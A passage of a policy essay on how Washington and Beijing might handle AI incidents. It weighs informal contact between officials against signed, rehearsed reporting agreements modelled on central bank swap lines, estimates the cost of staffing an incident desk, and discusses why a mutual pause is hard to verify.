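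Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes hand-holding and a brief hug. "As long as you and I are in charge", Trump told Xi, they would never have a problem. He was claiming that personal ties keep the peace, but he was relying on both men staying in office, and his term ends in January 2029. The two men had been meeting about as often as central bank governors do in some parts of the year, while their governments quarrelled over American restrictions on advanced AI chips.

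Their friendliness may still have been useful, since a channel between rivals needs permission from the top and the two leaders gave it. But rapport between leaders doesn't settle the practical details in advance. If an AI agent breaks into a Chinese network at three in the morning, an American official will have to know which number to call, what to say and how much of the company's record he may send.

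### Regular contact or a signed agreement

In their September 2026 article *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology argue for contact between the two governments. The history of the swap lines gives this view some support, because personal ties seem to have helped most when an arrangement was new, as Coombs and Koszul's was in 1962. AI incident reporting is at about that stage. Its terms are unsettled, and neither side is sure what the other would accept. People who meet regularly can find out without making an offer that their governments would have to defend.

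Keeping a few dozen officials and engineers in contact would cost little money, though they would need travel budgets and time away from other work. Contact also has less visible drawbacks. The G10 dinners created insiders and outsiders, and a small country whose officials aren't included might learn of a dangerous model late or not at all. A regulator who depends on friendly calls from a company may be slower to fine it. Each meeting between rivals is also a chance to collect intelligence, so security services will want to limit who attends and what they say, which makes friendships harder to form.

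The standing swap lines are the main argument for signed and rehearsed agreements, because the six central banks that shared them had nothing to negotiate in March 2020. An equivalent agreement for AI would state what a company or government must report, how soon, to which office, and what the recipient may do with the information. The parties would also need to practice using it. If OpenAI and Services Australia had sent each other one test message, they would probably have discovered that a notice to the public inbox could sit unread for a day and a half.

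The agreement itself need not cost much either. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week:

168 ÷ 40 = 4.2

Five people could cover the desk, not counting holidays and illness, and ten could keep both an engineer and an interpreter on duty at all times. Detection costs far more. OpenAI's review of old records, at $500,000 a day, comes to about $15 million a month, and monitoring new runs as they happen costs extra. A government that pays for the desk without requiring companies to look for incidents gets the less useful part of the system.

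Written rules also have drawbacks. Negotiators may spend years defining an incident and then face one that their definition does not cover. Companies will complain, sometimes rightly, that reports expose their secrets, and Triolo told VOA that a US–China channel would last only if both sides protected sensitive information. An agreement also cannot guarantee cooperation, since the Fed may refuse a draw even on a standing swap line and a government can choose not to answer a hotline.

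The evidence from Australia suggests that countries on good terms would do better to invest first in detection and a deadline, and to add known technical contacts because they cost so little. The order is less clear for the United States and China. Neither government can compel the other's companies to report, and neither will readily believe a notice it can't check. Their technical staff may have to meet regularly first, so that each side has some idea of how the other investigates incidents and whether its past reports were true.

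Rivalry hinders other kinds of exchange the most. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a United States that is ahead in AI and a China close enough to believe it can catch up. Under those conditions, neither country has much reason to lend the other computing capacity or open its best models for testing. The Fed had nothing comparable to fear from the ECB, because a European bank that got dollars from the Fed didn't become a threat to American banks.

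A mutual pause is harder still. If both countries stop, both may be safer, but each would gain an advantage in the race by secretly carrying on while the other stopped. Like the swap lines, a pause could have short terms. Two governments could pause for four weeks at a time, the length of the ECB's first draw, so that a cheat could gain four weeks at most before the next check. But the Fed knew on day 28 whether it had its dollars back. Governments would need inspectors or some technical means of monitoring each other's data centres, and without that each renewal would again rest on trust alone. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Notifying a rival of an accident requires much less cooperation, because the sender can benefit even if the rival never reciprocates.
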